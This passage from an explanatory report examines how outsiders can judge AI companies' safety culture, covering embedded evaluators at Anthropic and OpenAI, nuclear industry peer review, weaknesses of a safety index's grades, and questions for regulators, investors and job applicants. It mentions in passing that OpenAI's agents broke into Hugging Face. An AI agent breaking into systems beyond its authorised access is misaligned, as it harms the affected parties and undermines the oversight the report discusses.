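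NIST does not score or certify companies, so a company can say it follows the framework even if no outsider has checked. An investor who hears this claim should ask who assessed the company and what shortcomings they found.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR access similar to an employee's. Its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*, compares them to examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

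OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These evaluators could learn things about culture that no index can show. Someone with an employee's access may see how a manager replies when an engineer raises a doubt in an internal discussion. But none of the terms described above includes assessing culture, and an organisation that specialises in testing models may not report what it notices about managers. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident, for instance, did not examine how OpenAI ran its own investigation. A company that wants its culture assessed would need to include that in the agreement, and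 some of the assessors should know how to study organisations.

The comparison with bank examiners is also generous to METR. Bank examiners have legal powers, and the NRC stations its own inspectors at every operating American nuclear plant, where the owner can't refuse them. METR depends on an agreement with the company it assesses, and an evaluator who hopes to be invited back may soften a criticism.

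Staff who fear they could be fired for speaking frankly will tell an embedded evaluator little, so the dispute over the researchers OpenAI fired in the autumn is also relevant here.

### Inspection by peers in nuclear power

Nuclear operators also inspect one another's plants. American operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident, and operators worldwide founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989, after Chernobyl. Their review teams, which include experienced staff from other plants, spend about two weeks at a site. They watch people work, interview them, read records and tell managers what needs to improve.

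Peers have two advantages over most outsiders. A shift supervisor from another plant can tell when a control-room crew is following procedures without much thought. She also has a reason to be demanding, because an accident at one plant can turn the public and regulators against every plant.

Peer review results are mostly confidential. This encourages plant staff to be frank, but the public can't check whether the reviewers were too kind. Reviewers can also focus on the wrong things. After the 2011 accident at Fukushima, WANO gave more attention to plant design and preparation for severe accidents, and decided to review plants every four years instead of every six. American plants have far fewer unplanned shutdowns than they did in 1980, but regulation and equipment also improved, so we can't tell how much peer review contributed.

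AI companies would find peer review harder because they compete more directly and have secrets that an inspector could take back to a competitor. But a peer team wouldn't need to see model weights or training methods. It could compare ten launch decisions with the objections staff raised, trace the fixes for a few incidents, and interview the people involved. Recently retired staff from several companies could do this work under a confidentiality agreement. The team could give the company a full private report and publish a short statement of what it examined and whether the company had fixed the problems found in the previous review.

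### Objections to the ratings

Critics can object that the Index depends too much on its reviewers' discretion. It has no fixed weights within a domain, and the individual grades are confidential, so readers can't see how much the reviewers disagreed. If all seven reviewers had graded a domain and one had raised OpenAI's grade there by a full letter, the company's overall score would have risen by 1/42, or about 0.024, which would have been just enough to turn its C into a C+.

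This is a good reason to ignore small differences, such as the 0.01 between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, but not the gap between Anthropic's B for governance and xAI's F, which no single reviewer could have produced. Fixed weights also involve judgement, because someone has to choose them. Stelling and colleagues chose theirs, but they published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so a company can show where it thinks they went wrong. The institute could publish each reviewer's grades anonymously.

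The two assessments are also not fully independent. The Index uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its domain on safety frameworks, and AIWI supported the Index's research on whistleblowing policies. If both assessments criticise the same framework, an outsider shouldn't count that as two separate findings.

Relying on public material is a more serious problem. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and that its focus on observable practices "may undervalue crucial but hard-to-measure factors such as safety culture". Companies could partly fix this by publishing more, but a secretive company with a good culture will still get a worse grade than it deserves.

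One objection, then, is that ratings depend more on what companies disclose than on what they do. If Meta copied xAI's two sentences about speaking up into its framework, its score on that criterion could rise from zero to 75% even if no employee were any safer. Meanwhile, a company that reports its own incidents gives reviewers evidence they can count against it.

A published promise gives staff and regulators something to enforce. Under California's SB 53, a large developer can be liable for up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The Index also assesses conduct, and Meta's conduct cancelled out the benefit of its policy. It would help if raters graded disclosure and conduct separately, so that a frank account of an incident could raise a company's disclosure grade even if the incident lowered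 its conduct grade.

Readers also need to check how recent the evidence is. The Index's July grades use evidence only up to 3 June 2026, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and OpenAI dismissed its three safety researchers, so they don't reflect any of these events.

### Questions to ask

A regulator with the power to demand documents can ask:

- Which safety objections did staff raise before the last five launches, who answered them and when?
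- What did the last staff survey ask, how many people replied, and what were the results for the teams that test models?
- Where do the people who raised serious concerns two years ago work now?
- What did the company remove from its evaluators' reports, and do the evaluators agree that it was confidential?

Investors can ask the board most of these questions too. They should also ask whether safety staff ever meet directors without the chief executive, how much executives' pay depends on launch dates, and whether the company has enforced a non-disparagement agreement in the past five years. A director who can describe a launch that the company delayed for safety and what it lost by doing so is more convincing than one who quotes the company's safety framework.

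Job applicants can check whether the contract would stop them criticising the company after they leave, or let the company take back shares they had already earned. They can ask the hiring manager about the last time someone on the team objected to a decision, then ask a future colleague the same question when the manager isn't there. Someone who recently left the team may answer more freely than either, unless the company has made them promise not to.
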